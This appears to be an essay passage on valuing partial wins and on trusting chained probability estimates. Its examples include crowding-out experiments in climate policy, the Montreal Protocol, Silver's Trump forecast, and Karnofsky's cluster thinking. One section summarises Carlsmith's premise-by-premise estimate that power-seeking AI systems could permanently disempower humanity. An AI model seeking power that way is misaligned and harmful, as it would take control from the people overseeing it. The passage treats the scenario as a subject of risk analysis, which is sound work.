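Yudkowsky returned to the curve in 2022, in a post about "death with dignity", but this time he used it to encourage people whose chances looked hopeless. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, reads the post as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed because nobody has a plausible strategy for making advanced AI safe, that the right aim is to maximise the log odds of survival, and that the way to do this is to think of it as dying with dignity.

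Log odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit. Yudkowsky measured dignity on this scale, so a project that doubled a tiny chance of survival would add about one bit. Coral's advice to Topaz would add 2.3 bits, the same as advice that raised another project's chance of success from 15% to 47%. Someone who counts only bits will therefore miss the difference in how much the probability rises, which Coral used to justify giving up on Topaz.

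Yudkowsky changed the goal from survival, which either happens or doesn't, to raising the log odds of survival, which a person can do to any degree. His reasons were largely psychological. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds* lists three options for people who believe that nothing they do can make survival likely: try to change their psychology, which is hard; change their beliefs, which is known as hope; or change their goals.

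Ladish accepted the first two claims for the sake of argument, but he found the talk of dignity depressing and doubted that it would help him raise the odds. In his title, he recommends playing for "outs", which in card games are cards that could still turn a losing position into a win. A commenter replied that this is good advice only for people who know what all their outs are, and that everyone else should make generally good moves and learn more about the state of the game. An organisation can also change what it works on. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it would probably prioritise policy and communications over research.

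Log odds are more useful for finding out what people disagree about. One commenter imagined a research breakthrough that lowers an optimist's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, and a pessimist's from 99% to 98%. In percentage points, the optimist's estimate falls ten times as much as the pessimist's. But the odds of catastrophe fall by a factor of 2.25 for the optimist and about 2 for the pessimist, so both can credit the breakthrough with roughly one bit of progress, even though they disagree about how high the risk was before it.

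Another commenter gave the example of a combination lock in the dark, where nobody can see how many dials it has. Learning the first digit provides about 3.3 bits whether there are three dials or ten. For someone with time for only one guess, it raises the chance of opening the lock from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 if there are three dials, but only from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a billion if there are ten. The number of bits measures progress through the problem, but that progress may be worth very little.

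*Defence from extinction and log-odds* (Howes, 2021) considers the same scale for the three-layer model of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who count halvings instead. The two ways of counting nearly agree for small risks, because halving a 1% risk lowers its log odds by almost exactly one bit. They differ for large risks, and halving a 99% risk lowers its log odds by 6.7 bits.

Maximising average log odds as a final goal leads to bad choices. A commenter compared a certain 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble that is equally likely to leave a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The gamble is better because its overall chance of survival is 0.55%. But its average log odds equal those of a certain 0.32% chance, so someone maximising average log odds would turn it down. They might also avoid learning facts that bear on survival, since the news could push the odds a long way up or down.

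A reply defended log odds as a short-term guide only. A gambler who expects to make many more bets stakes a fraction of his money each time. Similarly, people who expect many more chances to multiply their odds can sensibly aim at multiplying them for now, although the probability itself is what counts in the long run. This defence holds only if the later chances come. Starting from 1,000,000 to 1 against, reaching even odds takes about twenty doublings. The first on its own adds one chance in a million, while the twentieth adds nearly 17 percentage points.

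### What would show a threshold?

The same doubling is worth nearly 17 points if other people supply the other nineteen, and almost nothing if they don't. If there is a 10% chance that they will, its expected value is about 1.7 points. A person who dismisses a partial win therefore has to be confident both that the threshold is far away and that other people will not close the gap.

The best evidence for a threshold is a rule or a physical fact. A committee without a quorum cannot pass anything, and a bridge has to reach the other bank. Without such a rule or fact, the best evidence may come from similar projects that stopped at different stages. If projects that got halfway or three quarters of the way achieved almost nothing, while completed ones succeeded, there is probably a threshold. If the benefits grew at each stage, there probably isn't one. A record of nothing but failures is weak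 evidence either way, because a project can also fail when each contribution slightly improves its chances.

A threshold is also more likely when an opponent is looking for weak points. Amber suggests securing a system by adding a password, and Coral objects that every part an attacker can reach has to be robust. The velociraptor enclosure has the same problem. Attackers who can choose where to strike will ignore the password and use whatever the builders left open.

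However, partial protection is often worth having even in computer security. In the comments on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* on LessWrong, a former employee of a fraud-prevention consultancy pointed out that some identity thieves already have most people's credit card details. Banks can reimburse the victims, and companies treat fraud as a small yearly cost, so they take some precautions and skip the elaborate ones that experts would like. Another commenter sided with the experts because small holes might unexpectedly grow. The two disagree about whether the losses will stay limited, and past losses are only partial evidence of that.

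Coral looks for limits of this kind by asking whether each drone carries only a little of the company's cash, whether the company could reimburse customers for a whole day's losses, and whether anyone checks the receipts daily. Amber says no. If she had said yes, each security improvement would have saved some money, and a partly secure system might have been good enough while the company fixed the remaining problems.

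People who believe in a threshold should be able to say roughly where it is. Bailey quotes a question Yudkowsky likes to ask, about the minimum policy that would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. An answer with a range is more informative, because in the village example a wider range made a small gift 1,700 times as valuable.

A donor can estimate how likely others are to close the gap from their budgets, their commitments, and whether they have kept going after earlier setbacks. It also matters whether unfinished work lasts. Money in the village fund will still be there next year, but if the village spends it on half a pier and a flood carries that away, later donors will have to start again. The villagers can avoid much of this risk by collecting pledges that fall due only if the total reaches the bridge's full cost of 80,000 euros.

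## Does a partial win make the harder step more or less likely?

The calculations so far assumed that a partial win leaves the probability of the harder step unchanged. This is reasonable when the harder step depends on a physical fact. Handing out mosquito repellent has no effect on whether a new vaccine works. But it could affect whether a parliament pays for a vaccination programme. Legislators might decide that the repellent is enough, or they might find vaccination easier to approve because the charity handing out repellent already has staff in every district.

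### Adding the effect on the harder step

Let q₀ be the probability of the harder step, B, without the partial win, A, and let q₁ be its probability with A. The four chances of success, s₀₀, s₁₀, s₀₁ and s₁₁, keep their earlier meanings, with the first subscript for A and the second for B. Without A, the overall chance of success is (1 − q₀)s₀₀ + q₀s₀₁. With A, it is (1 − q₁)s₁₀ + q₁s₁₁. Subtracting the first from the second and rearranging gives

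value of A = (s₁₀ − s₀₀) + q₁(s₁₁ − s₁₀ − s₀₁ + s₀₀) + (q₁ − q₀)(s₀₁ − s₀₀)

The first two terms are the earlier formula with q₁ in place of q. The last term is the change in the probability of B, multiplied by what B would achieve without A.

Suppose a foundation is considering the repellent, and the harder step is for parliament to fund vaccination. The chance of controlling the disease is 10% with neither, 11% with the repellent only, 60% with vaccination only and 62% with both. Parliament has a 10% chance of funding vaccination, but the repellent would lower this to 5%. The repellent's stand-alone value is 1 point. The interaction is also 1 point, which adds 0.05 points at a 5% chance of vaccination. The last term is the 5-point drop in that chance multiplied by the 50 points vaccination adds without the repellent, or −2.5 points. The repellent is therefore worth 1 + 0.05 − 2.5 = −1.45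 points.

The foundation would lower the overall chance of success from 15% to 13.55%, even though the repellent helps both when parliament funds vaccination and when it doesn't. "It helps either way" is a good argument for a partial win only if the win doesn't change which of the two happens.

To find the fall in q at which the repellent is worth nothing, it helps to write the formula another way:

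value of A = (value if q stays at q₀) + (q₁ − q₀)(s₁₁ − s₁₀)

If q stayed at 10%, the repellent would be worth 1.1 points. Each percentage-point change in q changes that value by 0.51 points, since success is 62% likely with both the repellent and vaccination and 11% likely with the repellent alone. The value reaches zero if q falls by 1.1/0.51, or about 2.2 points, to 7.8%. So the repellent does harm if it reduces the chance of vaccination by more than about a fifth. If it raised q by 2.2 points instead, its value would double.

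The harm a partial win can do by making the harder step less likely is limited, because q cannot fall below zero. The most that can be lost is q₀(s₀₁ − s₀₀), the value the harder step could be expected to add without the partial win. A partial win with a stand-alone value at least that large cannot do net harm in this way. The repellent could, because its stand-alone value is 1 point and the possible loss is 5. The network of health workers in the earlier example has a stand-alone value of 8 points and a possible loss of 2, so it would still be worth 6 points even if it removed every chance of a vaccine.

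If parliament had only a 1% chance of funding vaccination, the comparison for the repellent would be 1 point against 0.5, and the repellent could do no net harm either. So people who think the harder step is nearly hopeless have little reason to worry that a partial win will make it less likely. The worry makes more sense for someone who thinks the harder step has a fair chance and the partial win achieves little by itself.

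The formula also shows that a win with no direct benefit can be worth having. A survey that counts cases of the disease prevents no infections. But if the results raised the chance of a vaccination programme from 10% to 12%, the survey would be worth 2% of 50, or 1 point.

Two steps can be complements whether or not one makes the other more likely. The repellent and the vaccination programme are complements because the repellent adds 2 points with vaccination and 1 point without it. The repellent still does harm if it makes parliament less willing to act.

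### Why the probability might move

After a partial win, voters who see the government doing something may stop pressing it to do more. Winning it can also use up campaigners' limited money and favours, and the limited time a parliament has to debate the subject. A partial win can also lock in the weaker measure. For example, a company with a contract to supply repellent may lobby against moving the money to vaccines.

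Opponents of the harder step may even promote the partial win for these reasons. In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) mention campaigns that emphasise personal carbon footprints and play down companies' responsibility.

A partial win can also make the harder step more likely. It can create a constituency, meaning a group that benefits from going further. It can leave behind institutions, such as an agency that collects data and checks whether people follow the rules. The people who carry it out learn skills that the harder step will require. It can set a precedent, after which opponents can no longer argue that the government has no business acting at all.

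People can become complacent within minutes of reading about a new measure, but an industry may need a decade to grow large enough to influence a government. A short experiment is therefore much more likely to detect complacency than an industry's political influence.

### Experiments on crowding out

Researchers call it crowding out when one measure reduces support for another. In climate policy, the harder step is often a carbon tax, which charges people and companies for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. The partial win is often a nudge, which steers people without restricting their choices. For example, a government might have electricity companies put each household on a renewable plan unless the household opts out.

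In a study published in 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested whether such a nudge crowds out support for a carbon tax. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, on Springer Nature Communities, they recall the economist Richard Thaler complaining that the only reference anyone gave for the idea was a newspaper article, which Loewenstein had co-written.

In their first experiment, 201 online participants read about the nudge and a tax of 40 dollars per ton, and imagined themselves as policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing. The others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so nobody had to give up one to get the other. Support for the tax was 70% in the first group and 55% in the second. Later experiments varied the wording, the kind of nudge and the order of the decisions.

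| Version | Number of people | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Same, with the tax's costs stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Costs stressed, green nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Costs stressed, retirement savings nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| One decision after the other | 409 | 61% | 43% |
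| Same, with public policy graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Test of a remedy | 379 | 70% | 60% |

The retirement savings nudge is a useful control. If people simply disliked adopting two policies at once, it should have reduced support for the carbon tax too, but it didn't. The tax didn't reduce support for the nudge either, as about 86% of people supported the nudge whichever policy they considered first. More than half of the policy graduates had held jobs that influenced public policy, so the effect is not limited to people who have never thought about such choices.

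The size of the effect is less certain. When the researchers repeated their first experiment with twice as many people, the fall was between 8 and 9 points, down from 15. Chance could plausibly explain each of three results on its own (this one, the one after it and the one in the last row), although the whole series points clearly in one direction.

The last experiment also tested two remedies. When the researchers told people that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% without the message. When they explained that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes, 73% did. Neither message noticeably reduced support for the nudge. Participants in the first experiment had rated the nudge and the tax as roughly equally effective, so part of the problem was probably that people expected too much of the nudge.

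*How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) reviews this and related work and concludes that crowding-out effects are often small and that campaigners can avoid them. Raimi recommends being honest about how little a measure achieves, choosing measures that people see as similar to the larger policy, and presenting them as steps towards the same goal. In one study she cites, promoting plastic recycling to college students reduced their support for a campus nature-preserve fund. She reports that appeals to save energy for the environment's sake can raise support for climate policy, while appeals to save money can lower it.

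Later experiments conflict with this finding. Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Costly Distractions*, ran two experiments with 1,800 people on climate change, retirement savings and public health. People who had read about measures aimed at individual behaviour, such as awareness campaigns, were more likely to propose similar measures and to hold individuals responsible for the problem. They were also more likely to give to an organisation that educates individuals than to one that seeks systemic reform. The researchers attribute this to limited attention, so a smaller measure could crowd out a larger reform even if nobody thinks the smaller one is enough.

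Ghasemi and colleagues looked for the same pattern among 303 Iranians, 308 Australian students and 624 members of the Australian public. In the first two groups, some participants rated eight individual measures and two systemic ones, while others rated two individual measures and eight systemic ones. Participants from the Australian public saw only one kind of measure or took a science quiz. The mix of measures did not detectably change support for systemic policies in any of the three groups. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that the earlier result may have arisen because participants had to invent their own proposals, which could have prompted them to copy what they had just read.

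This makes it harder to treat crowding out as a general law, though it doesn't refute the 2019 experiments, because nobody in the newer study decided on a nudge and then on a tax. Ghasemi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sparkman and others in which recalling past environmental actions lowered support for a carbon tax, but the effect reversed when people considered how those actions fitted their values. Small differences in what people think about may therefore change the direction of the effect.

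Schwaiger, Holzknecht and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger project, *Collective Evidence on Behavioral Interventions Targeting Carbon Pricing Support*, with over 20,000 US adults. In it, 55 research teams each designed a trial of whether a behavioural intervention can raise support for a carbon price. The average effect was positive but very small, it varied between designs, and some interventions backfired. The project didn't test crowding out directly, but its results suggest that a single experiment on the same outcome could easily have given a misleading answer.

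### From support to probability

The formula uses the change in the probability that a carbon tax passes, but a survey measures only the change in support. Suppose the tax needs a majority in a referendum, and the actual vote follows a bell curve around the forecast with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a nudge crowds out 5 points of forecast support, the probability of passing falls by about 14 points if the forecast was 60% (from 98% to 84%), 34 points if it was 50% (from 50% to 16%), and 2 points if it was 40% (from 2.3% to 0.1%).

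The starting level of support in a survey may also be far too high. In *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2019) estimated that campaigning reduced support for Washington State's failed carbon tax initiatives of 2016 and 2018 by 20 percentage points, slightly more than the largest fall in the nudge experiments. Those experiments can't show whether a nudge would still reduce votes for the tax after months of advertising about energy prices.

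Effects may also change over time. *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*, a 2025 paper, notes that most studies measure effects immediately and that a growing body of work finds they fade quickly. Living with a policy may change opinions in ways that reading about it does not. In *How Malleable Are Pro-environmental Preferences?*, researchers told some people in Luxembourg that support for urban congestion charges tends to rise after cities introduce them. This information had little or no effect on their attitudes to a carbon tax.

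### Policies that prepare the way

Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, describe choosing early climate policies for their effect on later ones. They call this policy sequencing and illustrate it with Germany and California. The planner identifies an obstacle to a stricter policy, such as high costs or powerful opponents, and chooses a first policy to weaken it.

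This argument uses sequential reasoning to support partial wins. The planner still works backwards from the final goal, but also considers how the first step changes the probability of the next. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024), a post on an environmental law blog, says that the earliest climate policies threaten powerful industries and lack strong interest groups to defend them. It recommends that these policies focus on building new supporters and converting existing groups. On this view, a solar panel subsidy that cuts emissions only slightly could still be a good first policy if it creates thousands of solar companies that later lobby for a carbon price.

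Sequencing also requires someone to take the later steps. *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*, a statement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, discusses German plans to close a few gigawatts of coal capacity by regulation. For the closures to have a lasting effect on overall emissions, it recommends linking them to higher carbon prices in the following decade.

Evidence for sequencing came mostly from individual countries and sectors until Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) examined the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*. They found a consistent pattern of sequences leading towards carbon pricing, which makes it less likely that Germany and California are unusual.

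However, a consistent order is weaker evidence than it appears, because governments might pass the easiest policies first. Suppose 90 of 100 countries introduce subsidies, and 18 of these later adopt a carbon price. Of the 10 countries without subsidies, 2 adopt one. Subsidies then precede 90% of carbon prices, but countries adopt a carbon price at the same 20% rate with or without them. To show that the first policy helped, researchers would need to compare countries with and without it that were otherwise equally likely to adopt the second.

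### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, began as a partial win. According to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, it required developed countries to halve their consumption of CFCs, the best known of these chemicals, from 1986 levels by 1998. In London in 1990, governments agreed to aim for a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, according to *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol*, they brought the CFC deadline up to 1996 and added controls on more chemicals. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, reports that emissions of ozone-depleting substances are falling and expects the ozone layer to recover fully around the middle of this century.

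Several features of the treaty probably made it easier to tighten. Adjustments to the limits on chemicals already covered apply automatically to every country that has ratified it, so governments don't have to ratify each change. The treaty also provides for regular assessments, which the parties cite in UNEP's *Annex I* as the basis for their 1990 adjustments. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, which stopped producers from moving there, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The London meeting added a fund to help developing countries take part.

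But new evidence could also explain the tightening. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991) justified approving the London changes by citing new scientific evidence that the original controls were too weak. That evidence might have led to a strict treaty even without the 1987 agreement. The two explanations are compatible, since new evidence gives governments a reason to act and an existing treaty gives them a quick way to do it. The harder step did follow the partial win, but the formula also requires q₀, the chance that the harder step would have happened anyway.

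The Montreal Protocol is also famous because it succeeded. A sample of only treaties that governments later strengthened will show that every one began weaker, but it will leave out the weak treaties that stayed weak. A fair study would choose first agreements without regard to what happened next and count how many grew stronger.

### Estimating the direction for a new case

Neither kind of evidence can show whether a new partial win, such as a modest law on AI, would make the harder step more or less likely. The experiments have control groups, but they measure what people say shortly after reading about a policy. The historical cases follow real decisions over decades, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the first step. The two kinds of evidence also capture different mechanisms, so a nudge could reduce support for a carbon tax this year and still help create companies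 that campaign for one ten years later.

The details of the case are a better guide than a general rule. A partial win is more likely to crowd out the harder step if the same people decide on both measures, if they overestimate what the first achieves, and if the harder step is close to a vote. It is more likely to help if it gives somebody an incentive to support the next step, or if it includes a procedure for tightening the rules. Its supporters can influence some of these conditions, for example by saying openly how much of the problem will remain.

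If the direction is still unclear, the foundation can average over the possibilities. Suppose the repellent would either lower the chance of a vaccination programme from 10% to 5%, which would make the repellent worth −1.45 points, or raise it to 15%, which would make the repellent worth 3.65. If the two are equally likely, the average is 1.1 points, the same as if the repellent had no effect on parliament. Before counting its cost, the repellent is worth having unless the foundation thinks the fall is more than about 72% likely.

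## How far can an estimate built from a chain of probabilities be trusted?

The calculations so far took every probability as given, but somebody has to guess them, and multiplying guesses compounds their errors. An analyst who puts each of ten steps at 80% when the true figure is 90% will get 11% for the whole chain instead of 35%. Other mistakes make the estimate too high, so an analyst can't tell which way to correct an estimate just from knowing that it came from a chain.

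### Errors that make a chain look too likely

People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, a single, outspoken 31-year-old who as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

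Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That explanation works less well for another experiment in the same paper, in which nobody saw both versions. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. Others estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high.

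The invasion gives a reason for the break in relations, which makes the longer story easier to believe. A plan with many steps can seem convincing in the same way, because each step helps explain the next, even though each added step makes the whole plan less likely to succeed.

Multiplying explicit probabilities prevents this mistake, because the product is never larger than its smallest factor. But the product still leaves out any step that nobody thought of. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten propositions that together support signing up for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. He thought each had a probability of 50–80%, according to GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, the 2014 post in which Karnofsky set out his two terms. If all ten are at 50%, the product is about 0.1%. If all are at 80%, it is about 11%.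 So a range that looks fairly narrow for each step leaves the product uncertain by a factor of about 110.

Even that range is too narrow if one of the ten propositions is far less likely than it seems. Karnofsky gives the example of a step whose probability should have been 1 in 100,000. With the other nine at 80%, the chance of revival would then be about 1.3 in a million. Including forgotten steps would also lower the estimate, though less dramatically if each is likely. Five more steps at 90% each would reduce it from 11% to about 6%.

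People who build a chain also tend to examine the links they know best. In *What's Really Wrong With Cryonics*, Bryan Caplan recalls that when Hanson went through his list, he spent almost all his time on scientific fields and their progress. But several conditions for revival are social, such as whether anyone in the future will be willing to pay for it.

Readers are also not good at noticing omissions. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. People who saw a version without several of the major causes should have moved all the probability of those causes to the branch for other problems, but they moved only a small part of it.

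### Errors that make a chain look too unlikely

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver wrote that Donald Trump would have to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination for president, from a crowded field of candidates to a possible fight at the party convention. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage and about a 2% chance overall. Six independent stages at 50% give 1.6%.

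Trump's win alone doesn't show that the 2% estimate was wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The position in late March 2016 is better evidence against the estimate. Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied 25%, because two stages remained and he had given Trump a 50% chance of passing each.

The mistake was probably to treat the stages as independent. Suppose that in 2015 there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass any stage with probability 90%, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, who would pass any stage with probability 40%. Judged in advance, his chance at any single stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50%, just as Silver thought. But his chance of passing all six is

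0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ = 11%

This puts Trump's overall chance at about 11%, seven times the 1.6% estimate. A weak candidate would rarely survive four stages, so four wins raise the chance that Trump is strong from 20% to 86.5%. His chance of passing the last two stages is then 72%, close to the markets' estimate. A simpler calculation gives a similar overall chance of 16%, assuming that Trump has a 50% chance at the first stage and that each success raises his chance at the next to 80%.

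Silver's reasoning about the last stage shows how easy it is to forget this. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes him arguing that if Trump got that far, the party would go to extraordinary lengths to avoid nominating him. But by then party leaders would already have failed to stop him several times, which is evidence about how much they can do.

*We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver as later saying that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. He said that his early forecasts had not come from a statistical model, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, and he didn't mainly blame the stages. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed about the missing model and added that the data had pointed to Trump for a long time. Ignoring such data can make a one-stage estimate wrong as easily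 as a six-stage one.

Arbital calls this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy: someone lists many stages, assigns each a probability and multiplies them to get a small number. This can make almost any event look unlikely, including ones that happen. Dependence between stages is one cause of the error, and leaving out alternative routes is another. Trump collected enough delegates before the convention to avoid a fight there, so the sixth stage was unnecessary. Dropping it would have doubled Silver's figure to 3.1%.

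A third cause is reluctance to give probabilities close to 100%. Suppose a courier delivers 90% of parcels on time, and each delivery has ten steps. Each step must then succeed about 99% of the time. Someone who gives each step only 95%, for fear of overconfidence, will estimate a 60% chance of on-time delivery, and someone who gives each step 80% will estimate 11%. A sceptic can lower the estimate further by dividing the journey into more steps.

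Yudkowsky concluded that people should avoid this style of reasoning altogether, and called a cryonics estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman an especially bad case. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that he had wanted cryonics to work and had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. For example, he thought the cost of running a revived mind on a computer was unlikely to be an obstacle, because a society that had reached that stage would probably have very cheap computers. He had also considered other routes, but left out physical revival of the body because he put its chance below 0.1%.

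Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine that several unlikely things have happened and to change one's beliefs as much as one would if they had. His first version also had so many categories for "other" problems that together they implied a 75% chance of failure. But he thinks the method is usually good, and points out that businesses use it all the time. A company can predict how many visitors to its website will become customers much more accurately by estimating the share who pass each step than by guessing the final figure.

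The business example supports the arithmetic more than it supports estimates about cryonics, because a company can count how many people pass each step, whereas nobody has observed a revival. Kaufman (2012), in *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, reports that people who had broken the question into potential problems and worked through them still disagreed widely, putting the odds of success between 1 to 4 (about 20%) and 1 to 435 (about 0.2%).

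Still, Yudkowsky's advice goes too far. Conditional probabilities multiply correctly however many there are, and abandoning the chain leaves a forecaster with a single guess that is harder to criticise. A good check is to assume that the early stages have succeeded and estimate the final outcome directly. In 2015, Silver could have asked himself what chance he would give Trump if Trump had already won the first four stages. An answer well above 25% would have shown him that his estimates for the remaining stages were too low.

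### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a chain of this kind to estimate the risk that, by 2070, advanced AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. His report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), uses the term "APS systems" for AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand the strategic importance of power. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

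| Premise | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful, high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
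| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He worried that the six-premise format might have influenced him, so he reworked the argument into three premises and again got about 5%. He admitted this was a weak check, because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six.

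In May 2022 Carlsmith reported that his estimate had risen above 10%. Small increases in the probabilities of individual premises could produce this large change. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% is enough to double the product.

Critics disputed the form of the argument as well as the numbers. Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that humanity's survival, rather than catastrophe, depends on a chain of conditions all being met, so one failure is enough for disaster. Someone who names three such conditions and gives each a 50% chance will get an 87.5% chance of disaster. Reluctance to use extreme probabilities therefore lowers the estimated risk when the chain lists conditions for catastrophe and raises it when the chain lists conditions for survival.

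Even among people who agree on the direction, the number of premises is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument and lists as a precondition that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training. Multiplying in a separate probability for this precondition would lower the estimate, although the probabilities for the later premises may already account for it. Carlsmith's 5% is therefore best read as a record of what he believed in 2021, with the steps laid out so that others could say where they disagreed.

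### Karnofsky's alternative

Karnofsky proposed limiting how much any one fragile chain can affect a decision. A sequence thinker breaks a decision into key questions, makes a best guess on each, and accepts the conclusion that follows from this one model. A cluster thinker weighs several models, or perspectives, which can include detailed calculations, expert opinion, and the record of similar plans.

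He compares two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Charity B does basic research to improve the odds that humans will eventually colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar, then lowers the estimates to allow for doubts. In his example, charity A's estimate falls by 50% twice, so a quarter of it remains. Charity B's falls by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, so one part in 8,000 remains.

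These adjustments reduce charity B's estimate 2,000 times as much as charity A's. But space could hold so many future people that B's original estimate was a billion times A's, which would leave B ahead by a factor of 500,000. A cluster thinker considers the same facts and chooses A. The calculation counts only a little in B's favour because it is so uncertain. Expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the record of similar charities all favour A, and the cluster thinker is fairly confident about each.

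The difference comes from cluster thinking's cap on the influence of uncertain arguments. Under this cap, a very uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty has no more influence than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising. The cap depends on an argument's robustness, meaning how unlikely its conclusion is to change with more information.

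Karnofsky recommends this mainly for final choices, partly because it limits the damage from a missing or badly wrong number, like the weak link in Hanson's chain. He also asks the reader to imagine being drunk and finding a clever argument for jumping from a height. Lowering the estimated benefit to allow for drunkenness won't help much, because the drunk person chooses the adjustment. A firm limit on strange and uncertain arguments is safer. For similar reasons, he thinks cluster thinking makes people slower to justify clear, immediate harm with a huge but speculative future benefit.

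He also argues that a calculation can include only the outcomes people have thought of, and he expects most effects of charitable work to be ones they haven't. Expert opinion and ordinary moral rules may be better guides to those effects, since they can reflect experience that nobody has written down. This is plausible for familiar kinds of action but less so for new ones, where experts may have little experience to draw on.

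He still thinks the world needs more sequence thinking. A chain of explicit steps can lead to an unconventional idea that expert opinion and common sense would have ruled out at the start, and it lets other people see which step they reject. Sequence thinking also helps people study a subject deeply. He finds that those who use it heavily often ask naive questions at first but end up understanding more. He says GiveWell's cost estimates probably did more good by provoking debate about its assumptions than by ranking its top charities.

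So he advises using chains to find and discuss ideas, and several perspectives to make the final choice. He allows an exception for promising new ideas. It can be worth backing an organisation whose central argument is probably flawed if the organisation will test and improve the argument and backing it doesn't crowd out a better idea.

Robert Wiblin replied in the comments that the cap can make people ignore important facts. Suppose everyone believes that the solar system is all there is. A cluster thinker gives space colonisation top marks for scale but still prefers another charity. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger. The choice stays the same because space colonisation already had top marks. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking but fails in the cases that matter most.

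Nick Beckstead raised a similar objection. Suppose an action would be weird, rude and against company policy, but might prevent a nuclear meltdown. He wanted a method that could let the risk of a meltdown outweigh the other three considerations. (In his own example the meltdown was a reason against the action, but the difficulty is the same.) Karnofsky answered that certainty only limits an argument's weight, and that a moderately certain argument can still matter a lot. This answers the objection if there is a decent reason to expect a meltdown. But it doesn't settle how uncertain an argument must be before its weight is capped, and cluster thinkers could disagree about that as much as sequence thinkers disagree about a probability.

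### Weighting models by their uncertainty

In a separate technical note, *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) tried to show how the cap could follow from ordinary statistics. He begins with two bets that each pay $100, one if a fair coin lands heads and the other if a business he knows little about goes public. His best guess for the business, after some caution, is also 50%. Both bets therefore have an expected value of $50, but he thinks the second estimate should count for less. If only a third of his past investments had succeeded, that record should make him doubt his estimate for the business but not his estimate for the coin.

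Suppose there are n models. Model i gives an action the expected value eᵢ. If its author improved the model by adding missing factors and correcting mistakes, the estimate would probably change, and uᵢ is the standard deviation of that change. If the errors follow bell curves and are uncorrelated, the combined estimate is

(e₁/u₁² + … + eₙ/uₙ²) / (1/u₁² + … + 1/uₙ²)

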